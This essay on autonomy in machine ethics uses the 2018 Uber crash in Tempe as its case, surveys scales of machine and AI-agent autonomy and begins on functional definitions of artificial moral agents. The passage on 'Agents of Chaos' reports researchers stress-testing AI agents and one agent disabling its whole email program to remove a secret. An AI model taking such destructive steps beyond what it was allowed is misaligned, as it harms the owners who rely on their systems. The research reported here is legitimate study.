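# Autonomy in machine ethics, and the case for responsibility, control or impact in its place

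## What "autonomous" means for people and for machines

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build machines that act ethically, and of how to judge the conduct of machines that act without step-by-step human direction. Writers in the field commonly call such machines "autonomous". Philosophers had already used that word for more than two centuries to describe people who govern themselves, and some of them now think that it misleads the study of machines and propose starting from responsibility, control or impact instead. All four concepts can be applied to a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, which investigators documented to fractions of a second.

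### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking across the street with her bicycle, outside a crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, based largely on the car's sensor logs and cameras.

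The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a driving system still under development. The system worked only on routes that Uber had mapped, where it did all the driving, including changing lanes, overtaking, turning, and stopping at lights and signs. A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop, had driven itself for about 19 minutes, and was travelling at roughly 44 mph in a 45 mph zone.

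The software used data from radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's past positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

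| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
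| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown begins |
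| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the crash, but it was slowing for a right turn on its route, not for Herzberg.

The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would set off unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The company had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit allowed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second, it would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking harder would have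 made the impact less severe.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, assuming the sensors worked ideally, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

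That left the operator, whom Uber required to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet, which a second person in the car had done until Uber merged the two jobs in autumn 2017. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34 percent of the time in motion looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. Records from the streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data show no interaction at that point. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2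 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

### Self-legislation and self-operation

The NTSB wrote that the car was in "autonomous mode" and explained that this meant the driving system was controlling it. Engineers use "autonomous" in this sense, but the philosophical sense is older and requires much more.

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the concept first became prominent as a description of self-governing Greek city-states. Immanuel Kant applied it to the will in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where it means that a rational being gives the moral law to itself. Kant drew on the political meaning. Kleingeld, in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, points out that he was lecturing on legal and political theory while he was writing the book, and she uses the lectures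 to interpret the idea. Citizens of a self-governing state make the laws they must obey, and Kant's moral agent is in a comparable position. Kant's example of someone who falls short is a shopkeeper who charges honest prices because honesty keeps customers. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but out of self-interest. He would act autonomously if he charged fairly on a principle that he could accept as a law for everyone. Scholars still disagree about how literally to take the idea that moral agents make the law.

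Later philosophers tied autonomy less closely to a universal moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes Kant's notion from the autonomy of individuals in general. The 2003 version explains the latter as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulation. It is hard to say what makes a motive one's own. Harry Frankfurt, in his account of free will, answered that it depends on whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addict who hates his craving acts on a desire that he disowns. According to the entry's notes, Gerald Dworkin came to require only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. Moral autonomy, in a sense broad enough for Kant and his successors, is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons or laws that one recognises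 as one's own.

Engineering autonomy is a machine's ability to operate without direct human intervention. Vincent Müller, in his entry on the ethics of AI and robotics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the weaker, technical notion of autonomy and adds that it is relative to human control and comes in degrees. On his account, whoever is responsible must be autonomous in the strong sense, but a machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

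The Uber car had engineering autonomy for some tasks but not others, which a single label for the whole car hides. It could steer, overtake and stop at a red light without a person, but its designers made it rely on one when an emergency called for hard braking. Switching to "autonomous mode" also turned off a braking function that worked without human help, so in this respect the ordinary Volvo was more autonomous.

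The car does not appear to have had moral autonomy, however. Uber set its route, its four classes of object and its braking limit. After the crash, Uber's engineers removed the one-second delay, permitted hard braking to lessen an impact, and let the software treat crossing in mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. An outside origin cannot by itself disqualify a principle, since people also get principles from parents, schools and the law. But a person can later ask whether to keep what she was taught, which is the capacity Dworkin had in mind. The NTSB's description of the software includes nothing like this capacity, and the software applied the limit of 0.71 g without any means of judging whether it was a good limit.

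Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, warn that using the same word for people and robots can lead us to mistake a fact for a value. "Autonomous" describes how a robot works, but it sets a norm when applied to a person, because we owe respect to people's autonomy and hold them to account for how they use it. Anyone who confuses the two senses may credit a machine with a moral standing that nobody has argued for. Funk and Coeckelbergh regard a totally autonomous machine as conceivable, but as science fiction. They class present robots as tools that take over some problem-solving and, at most, some goal-setting, while people monitor them and step in when they fail. The arrangement in Tempe fits this description, except that the person was not monitoring the system.

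### Machines as subjects

Most of the ethics of technology concerns what people may build, sell, test and use. Machine ethics concerns how the machine itself should behave. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes AI systems as objects, which people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, for which the ethics is meant. Whether Uber should have tested on public roads with one operator per car is a question about people. Machine ethics covers questions such as whether a driving system should brake hard for something it cannot identify, even if it will then sometimes brake for nothing. People have to answer both kinds of question, and in Tempe the engineers answered the one about braking when they wrote the delay into the software.

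Definitions of machine ethics vary, so the boundary is less firm than this suggests. Some require only that machines behave acceptably towards their users, which Müller notes could include mere product safety. Others require machines to weigh moral considerations and explain their reasoning. Müller doubts that these definitions share a consistent notion. The weak ones apply "having an ethics" to machines that we would not normally think qualify, and the strong ones may describe machines that do not exist.

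Much of the disagreement concerns the word "agent". In the minimal sense, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that is only acted upon. Software engineers use the word for programs that sense their surroundings and respond, without implying that the programs have rights or duties. A moral agent is an agent that can have responsibilities and whose acts we can judge right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, because harm to it matters morally. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Philosophers have normally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient.

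Herzberg and the operator were both moral agents and moral patients. The car was an agent in the software engineer's sense, and the damage to its bumper did not wrong it. An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine said to be able to act in ways that can be judged right or wrong, and authors disagree about what this requires. If the car qualified, it would be a moral agent without being a moral patient, which the traditional assumption rules out.

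### Responsibility, control and impact

"Who was responsible for Herzberg's death?" can mean at least three things. It may be a question about causal responsibility, or what brought the death about. Software or a wet road can be responsible in this sense, just as a person can. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

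The question may instead be about the duties that come with a role. In ordinary traffic, Müller writes, the car maker is responsible for technical safety, the driver for driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. In Tempe the operator had her four tasks, and her supervisors had video of operators at work, which they rarely reviewed. Someone can fail in a role without that failure causing harm. Uber had a policy of drug-testing its operators but never tested this one, before or after the crash. That was a failure of duty, but the NTSB found that operator impairment played no part in the crash.

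Blame is a separate question from cause. People are answerable for what they did when others can fairly demand an account of it and blame them if the account is poor. The NTSB does not judge this, since by its own rules it "does not assign fault or blame", but its findings show why it is hard to move from cause to blame. People are very bad at watching for failures in automation, and they get worse as the automation gets more reliable, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of this tendency and criticized Uber for not guarding against it. But she was also streaming television, against company policy. How much automation complacency lessens her blame for that is a moral judgement.

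Control, in its plainest sense, is the power to determine what a machine does and to change or stop that action while it is under way. Impact is the morally relevant difference a system makes to people or other beings, regardless of who or what caused it.

Any of these could serve as the organising concept of machine ethics, which determines what questions researchers ask first and which cases they treat as alike. Kant's followers claimed that moral autonomy had this role in ethics as a whole. Müller asks whether machine ethics should perhaps consider the distribution of risk before responsibility, since we do not assume that somebody is responsible for every event. We would then ask who was exposed to the test cars on North Mill Avenue, and who stood to gain from them, before asking whom to blame.

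The choice of concept also changes which cases belong together. The NTSB compared Tempe with crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018, in which drivers had relied too much on automation and stopped paying attention. The cars in those crashes had only driver-assistance systems, which the NTSB elsewhere carefully distinguishes from systems like Uber's that take over the whole driving task. Tempe is therefore in a different class from the other two if cases are sorted by engineering autonomy, but all three belong together if they are sorted by control, because in each a person who was supposed to be supervising a machine was not. The same report also compares Herzberg's death with 15 fatal pedestrian crashes from 2016, in six of which alcohol or other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions, and that comparison doesn't depend on what was driving the car.

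## Scales of machine autonomy since 1978

Uber divided the driving in Tempe between its software and an operator. Engineers have graded such arrangements since the 1970s, usually on a scale from a machine that does nothing by itself to one that operates without people. They disagree about what increases along the scale. In 2012 a board that advises the US Secretary of Defense recommended abandoning such scales. Researchers have since revived them for AI agents, which are systems, now usually built on a language model, that plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal.

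### Dividing a job between a person and a computer

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Much of the work was too deep for divers to do safely, and no robot could yet do it alone. Engineers were therefore adding computers that could act by themselves for short periods, while a person checked on them, gave them new instructions or took over. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, paraphrased here.

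| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | Does all the planning and deciding |
| 2 | Lists options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Lists options and recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to take it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
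| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice before carrying it out | Can stop it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report | May hear nothing |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Has no guaranteed part |

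Suppose the job is to take a nut off a bolt. At level 5, the computer plans the grip and the turn, and the arm stays still until the operator approves. At level 6, the arm moves unless she stops it. At level 7, she is told only after the arm has removed the nut. The arm needs the same skill at all three levels, but the operator has less chance to prevent a mistake at each higher level.

At levels 7 to 9, the computer does the whole job every time, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the operator. The scale therefore combines who decides with what the operator is told, though the two can vary independently. An operator may, for example, receive a full report from a machine she cannot stop.

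In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision, each of which can have a different level of automation. In the undersea example, a camera might find the nut automatically while the operator judges from the picture whether the thread has rusted. The computer might then propose a tool for her to approve, and the arm might turn the nut unaided. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator the new task of coordinating with the machine.

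For cars, the industry returned to a single scale, the six levels of J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. At level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A level 3 system needs a person who is ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the car to a safe state by itself, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A level 5 system works wherever a human driver could.

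SAE assigns these levels to driving features rather than to whole cars, so a car that assists on motorways and parks itself may have two levels. It also advises against calling any of them "autonomous". One reason, close to the philosophers' complaint, is that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

Hellström (2013), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, replaced discrete steps with "autonomous power", the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can perform on its own. This makes autonomy a matter of degree and lets us compare a landmine with a drone without first deciding whether either is "autonomous". But autonomous power measures only what a machine is able to do, so it stays the same if operators forbid the machine to use half of its abilities,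 whereas the machine's level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale falls.

### Autonomy in software agents

Designers of software agents could not always define autonomy in relation to one operator, because their programs also dealt with other programs. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, called an agent autonomous if it operates without the direct intervention of people or others and has some control over its own actions and internal state. They listed taking the initiative as a separate feature, so a program that waits for requests can still be autonomous in their sense if it handles each request unaided.

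In the early 2000s, Castelfranchi and Falcone regarded "x is autonomous" as incomplete. The full statement is "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where μ is an action or goal and y is whoever or whatever x might depend on. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous about its path around the furniture with respect to its owner, who does not steer it. It is not autonomous about when it cleans, because the owner sets the timer. It is also not autonomous about its path with respect to the manufacturer, whose servers compute its map, because it would get lost if the company shut them down.

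The cleaner has one answer for each combination of task and party, and there is no obvious way to add them up. Counting the combinations would not help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the tasks. Anyone who gives the cleaner a single level of autonomy has to choose which task and which party matter, and often doesn't state that choice.

Other researchers wanted a definition that did not depend on comparisons. Michael Luck and his colleagues argued in 2002 that an agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals. The vacuum cleaner might qualify in a modest way, since it returns to its dock to recharge without anyone telling it to. But its designers wrote the rule that sends it there, and a critic could say that they generated the goal. The definition therefore shifts the dispute from what counts as autonomous to what counts as a machine's own goal. It also makes autonomy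 independent of success, because a machine could generate goals and achieve none of them.

### The Defense Science Board's advice to drop levels

The US Department of Defense paid for many studies of levels of autonomy to help design drones and other unmanned vehicles. A task force reviewed many of them for the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and advised the department to stop using levels. It also thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base when a vehicle loses contact.

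One reason for their advice was that a vehicle can operate at several levels at once. A drone can hold its course unaided while a person studies the camera images and a computer proposes a new route for someone to approve. The division of work also changes between take-off, flight and landing, so one level cannot describe a whole mission. The task force also complained that levels had led developers to concentrate on the computer and neglect its collaboration with the operator. The resulting designs provided specific functions but did not help people and machines handle surprises together.

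The task force did not blame Sheridan for all this. Developers had used his taxonomy, which was a way of describing systems, as a plan for building them. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the task force as saying that readers often misinterpret the taxonomy to mean that a vehicle operates at a single level and that each level is a harder engineering target than the last.

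The Defense Science Board recommended looking at a design in three ways instead of using levels. The first is by rank, since a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and a computer may take part in each. The second is by phase, because a function may suit a computer on a routine flight but not after the target changes. The third is by trade-off. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones, and designers should address that trade-off explicitly before they build the system.

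The objection about simultaneous functions is sound against a single scale, but Parasuraman and colleagues had already allowed one system to have several levels twelve years earlier. The task force also kept more of the earlier scales than its advice suggests. It dropped the separate levels but still placed autonomy on a single line, "a continuum from complete human control of all decisions" to high-level supervision of a computer that performs many functions.

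### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues also rejected a single scale. They point out that "autonomous" has two senses in everyday use. It can mean self-sufficient, like a person who can live without help, or self-directed, like a region that runs its own affairs. A machine can have either property without the other. Its self-sufficiency is how far it can do a task without help, and its self-directedness is how far it is free, or permitted, to act without outside control.

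Their chart puts self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical one, with a characteristic problem in each corner. A machine that is low on both, such as an undersea arm that somebody has to move joint by joint, is a burden to its operators. They call the problem in the corner for high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness under-reliance, and NASA's early Mars rovers are an example. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them, but failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed them in detail.

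A household thermostat is high on both axes for its one small task because it can keep a room at a set temperature without supervision. The authors label this corner "not well understood" because people struggle to work with a capable, independent machine if they cannot tell what it is doing or will do next. A thermostat hardly has that problem, so the label describes a risk for complex machines, not something true of every machine in the corner. The authors also imagine using a home thermostat as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, where it would be just as free to act but no longer up to the job. The same device, unaltered, would then be in the remaining corner, over-trust, where a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify.

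The authors recommend that designers raise both qualities together while making the machine easier to understand. They add that only people decide how much authority to delegate and are held responsible for the outcome. On this view, people grant a machine self-directedness. The right amount depends on the stakes as well as the machine's skill, so NASA may have had good reason to under-use its rovers.

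Bradshaw and colleagues raise seven further objections to levels. The most damaging is that levels do not always have a clear order. If one rover picks its own route but asks before drilling, and another follows a set route but drills without asking, neither is plainly the more autonomous. Their other objections are that autonomy depends on context, and that levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, make simultaneous activities look like a sequence, ignore teamwork, give designers too little guidance and do not centre on people. The last objection is weak against Sheridan and Verplank, who gave the person a part in almost every level.

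These criticisms are not independent of the Defense Science Board's. The board's report prompted the article, and the board had drawn on a book co-written by David Woods, who also co-wrote the article with three others. Both the report and the article rest on experience with military and space systems and on earlier research into automation. Neither reports an experiment in which designers worked with and without levels, so their case depends on their arguments. Of these, the ones about order and context hold for any machine.

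### Levels return for AI agents

Despite the criticism, the language of levels entered law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which its recitals explain as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act does not number the levels, and the duties it imposes depend mainly on a system's purpose and risks. Even a thermostat has some independence, so the definition distinguishes AI from ordinary machinery more by requiring that the system infer how to generate its outputs.

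There is no standard definition of "agent" either, according to Lassiter and Bent (2026), whose *Defining AI Agents* treats autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which systems can be more or less agent-like. OpenAI defines agents by their independence in accomplishing tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A model that chooses all its own steps but stops for permission before each one would satisfy Anthropic's definition more easily than OpenAI's.

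Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on permission. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that developers can choose the level, they keep the model, its tools and its computer the same and imagine a user asking at every level for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

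| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when invoked | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking the user for preferences and expertise | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
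| 4 | Approver | Chooses sources and data, asking only for passwords or sign-off | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the report and works around obstacles by itself | Read the log or shut the agent down |

Autonomy in this sense differs from the range of things an agent can do. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has more autonomy than one that can browse the web and write code but regularly asks its user for guidance. They grade what the 2013 chart calls self-directedness and leave self-sufficiency to other tests.

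In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show how far an agent's permissions can exceed its ability. They ran six agents, built on two different language models, on isolated virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers used them and tried to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, could run any command on their machines and could rewrite their own operating instructions. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

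Yet the team places these agents only at level 2 of a scale that Mirsky published in 2025, which runs from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its abilities and hand control to a person. Mirsky is on the team, so the placement probably reflects what the scale was meant to measure, but the team judged the level from observation and did not test it formally.

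The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and rarely used the scheduling functions that would have let them continue alone. Faults in those functions may partly explain this, but after fixing them the team still did not see the agents work independently without explicit instructions. The agents also did not reliably judge when to ask, since they requested guidance on routine work but went ahead with actions they could not carry out safely.

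An agent gets a higher level on Mirsky's scale for handing control to a person at the right moment, because that requires it to understand its own limits. Feng and colleagues instead assign a lower level to agents designed to consult their users more often. Improving an agent's judgement about when to hand over control could therefore raise its level on one scale and lower it on the other. Both scales are reasonable, but we can infer little about level 3 on one from level 3 on the other.

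Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile instead of a single ranking. They grade autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can perceive and change its surroundings), goal complexity (how difficult and many-layered its goals can be) and generality (the range of tasks and settings it can handle). A chess program, for example, would have low generality because it plays only chess, even though it may pursue a long, intricate strategy. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* would have high efficacy because they could change anything on their machines, but placing them at level 2 doesn't show this.

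### The argument against full autonomy

A scale of autonomy can also be used to argue for a limit on it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much the model determines what the program does. The scale runs from agents in which the model's output has no effect on the program's course to agents in which the model writes and runs new code without fixed constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, because errors can spread further before anyone catches them, and that developers should therefore not build agents at the highest level.

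Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of an agent at level 5 on their scale may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they see possible exceptions. One is an agent confined to a simulation that cannot affect the outside world. Another is work so complex that a user who intervened would add errors. The first seems stronger because it removes most of the possible harm. In the second, a user who cannot follow the work well enough to help would also struggle to notice that it had gone wrong.

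Risk also does not always rise with the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval at a single point. If the user approves with one click, the two pose similar risks. They also worry that users at level 4 will approve requests without reading them, and so fail to use their formal power to prevent harm.

The scales also disagree about which agents a ban would cover. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could write and run any code on their machines, which is the main ability that Mitchell and colleagues place at the top of their scale. Mirsky's level 2 makes the same agents sound limited. Their record supports the worry about handing over control, since an agent that cannot recognise its limits is more dangerous with wide permissions. That combination caused the trouble, and a rule for "fully autonomous" agents could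 miss it, depending on the scale used.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, whatever its degree of independence. A mandate is a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. An agent under a mandate is delegated, however long it works alone. A program that improves at a game by playing itself is therefore autonomous, while a coding agent working for a developer is not. The origin of an agent's goals makes no difference, so Ferreira rejects the test that Luck and his colleagues proposed. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who can shut it down and is responsible for it.

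This theory, which Ferreira does not test empirically, makes clear whom a delegated agent answers to, but it is less useful for deciding whether anyone is supervising the agent. A coding agent that reports every minute and one that runs unwatched for a week are both delegated, and the levels were meant to capture the difference between them.

The permission users give an agent also depends on what they think will happen. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what agents could do and when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. A developer may intend a product for level 4 and find that its users keep it at level 1. A label that records the intended level would then be a poor guide to the permission users give.

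### The old objections applied to the new scales

The newer scales meet some of the objections raised in 2012 and 2013. Feng and colleagues build theirs around the user, and much of their discussion of level 2 concerns teamwork, such as how to share a plan or pass a task from one partner to the other. They also account for context by proposing that an outside body issue each agent with a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and surroundings, so a certificate for a thermostat in a house would not cover one in Antarctica. The developer would have to renew the certificate after a change to the model, tools or surroundings.

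Simultaneous functions remain a problem. In the scale's own example of level 4, the agent chooses datasets without consulting anyone but asks the user to confirm the format of the report, so the user is an observer for the first decision and an approver for the second. The problem is less serious if the level is treated as a ceiling, because a regulator can forbid anything above level 4 without claiming that everything the agent does is at that level. But the regulator would still have to specify which decisions need approval, since permission to choose a report's format should not count the same as permission to delete a database.

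Their proposed test also brings back the confusion between ability and permission, because it mostly measures self-sufficiency, whereas the definition concerns self-directedness. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then allow more and more user involvement until the agent reached a set success rate. The least involvement that sufficed would determine its level. Suppose a developer designs an agent to accept corrections and let its user take over at any time, and it turns out to need no help. The test would put it at level 5, although the user has all the control of a collaborator. An incompetent agent with no means of accepting help would never reach the required success rate, although by design it belongs at level 5.

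Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, since one agent can delegate part of a job to another. An agent could then operate at level 1, under the constant direction of an agent at level 5, with no person involved in either's decisions. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula can describe this case, because the first agent is not autonomous with respect to the second but may be entirely autonomous with respect to any human being. A level 1 certificate for the first agent would be accurate but would give the public almost no information about human supervision.

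A profile such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's avoids ranking different qualities on a single scale, but each quality still needs its own scale. Autonomy is one of the four, so one still has to ask what a system is autonomous about, and with respect to whom. Profiles are also harder to turn into rules. A regulator can easily set a maximum level on a single scale, but with four separate grades it would have to decide whether to accept more generality in exchange for less efficacy.

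### The Tempe car on the scales

Uber's driving system was apparently meant to do all the driving but only on mapped routes, so it best fits SAE's level 4. The operator's duties fit level 2, since she had to supervise constantly, as a driver does with ordinary assistance features. Level 4 describes how the finished system was supposed to divide the work between human and machine, and the operator was there because Uber had not finished it.

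The operator also fits more than one of Feng and colleagues' roles. She could take the wheel at any moment, like a collaborator, but the software needed no input from her in normal driving, so she was an observer for most of the trip. The last seconds do not match any level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The software neither braked hard nor alerted her in time for her to brake hard herself. The scale's levels cover tasks that the computer does and tasks that it leaves to the person, but not a task that each is leaving to the other.

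Assigning a separate level to each function helps more. Uber's system gathered and analysed information and decided on manoeuvres automatically, but Uber restricted how it carried out one action, hard braking. The levels therefore show where the designers restricted the machine, but they don't show that its analysis was wrong, because a level describes who does a task, not how well they do it.

The car needs at least three positions on Bradshaw and colleagues' chart. Uber over-trusted it by letting it drive on public roads although it could not reliably recognise a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Its self-directedness in emergency braking was low because of the built-in delay. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own braking system, which looks like under-reliance if Volvo's simulations are a fair guide. The car thus had wider permission to keep going than to stop. This difference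 came from separate decisions by Uber, and a single level for the car would hide it.

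## Functional definitions for artificial moral agents since 2000

A scale of autonomy describes how people and a machine divide a job, but not whether anything the machine does can be right or wrong. Since about 2000, several philosophers have proposed functional definitions of moral agency, which depend on what a machine does and how its behaviour changes. On these definitions, some machines are artificial moral agents even though they lack consciousness, free will or a mind like ours. Three influential definitions include autonomy, but they differ in what it means and what role it plays.

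### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, hold that we cannot say whether something is an agent until we have chosen which of its features to observe. They call this choice a level of abstraction. In an example from *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi's later version of the paper, we overhear three people discussing something we cannot identify. A collector says it has an anti-theft device and has had one owner, a hobby mechanic says the engine is not the original, and an economist says spare parts are expensive. All three may be correctly describing the same car at different levels of abstraction. Floridi sees Alan Turing's imitation game as an earlier use of the method. Turing limited what a judge could observe to a typed conversation and asked whether a machine could pass for a person in it, rather than defining thinking.

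Floridi and Sanders describe a changing thing as a set of states with rules for moving between them. At a given level of abstraction, it is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change state without directly responding to something outside it. It is adaptable if its interactions can change its rules for changing state.

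Autonomy in this sense requires only two states and some way of getting from one to the other unprompted, so a swinging pendulum and a traffic light on a timer both have it. It differs from autonomy in engineering, which means operating without human help. A thermostat can do that for years, but Floridi and Sanders don't count it as autonomous because it switches the heating only in response to the temperature.

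### A machine that learns noughts and crosses

Their main worked example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads, which Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace plays noughts and crosses and always moves first. It has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face, counting mirror images and rotations as one. Each box contains beads, with one colour for each legal move. To make a move, someone finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the move it stands for.

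Menace learns after the game. If it lost, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box. If it tied, the operator puts each of those beads back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more.

Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for the centre, a corner and a side, so each opening has a one in three chance. Menace opens on a side and loses, which leaves three side beads out of eleven, or 27 percent. It then opens in the centre and wins. Seven of the box's fourteen beads are now centre beads, so the chance of a centre opening is 50 percent. After enough games, Menace stops making losing moves.

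Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much of this an observer sees.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game: the board after each move, and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A series of games, the beads and the written instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who watches a single game cannot tell that Menace learns. Someone who watches a tournament sees its way of playing change, and this looks like a change in its rules. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the instructions stay the same and that only the number of beads changes, which is part of the machine's state. Menace is therefore an agent only to an observer who knows a moderate amount about it.

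Its autonomy stays the same throughout, apparently because the reply is drawn at random, so the opponent's move never determines it. The difference in the verdict comes entirely from adaptability.

### Good and evil without a mind

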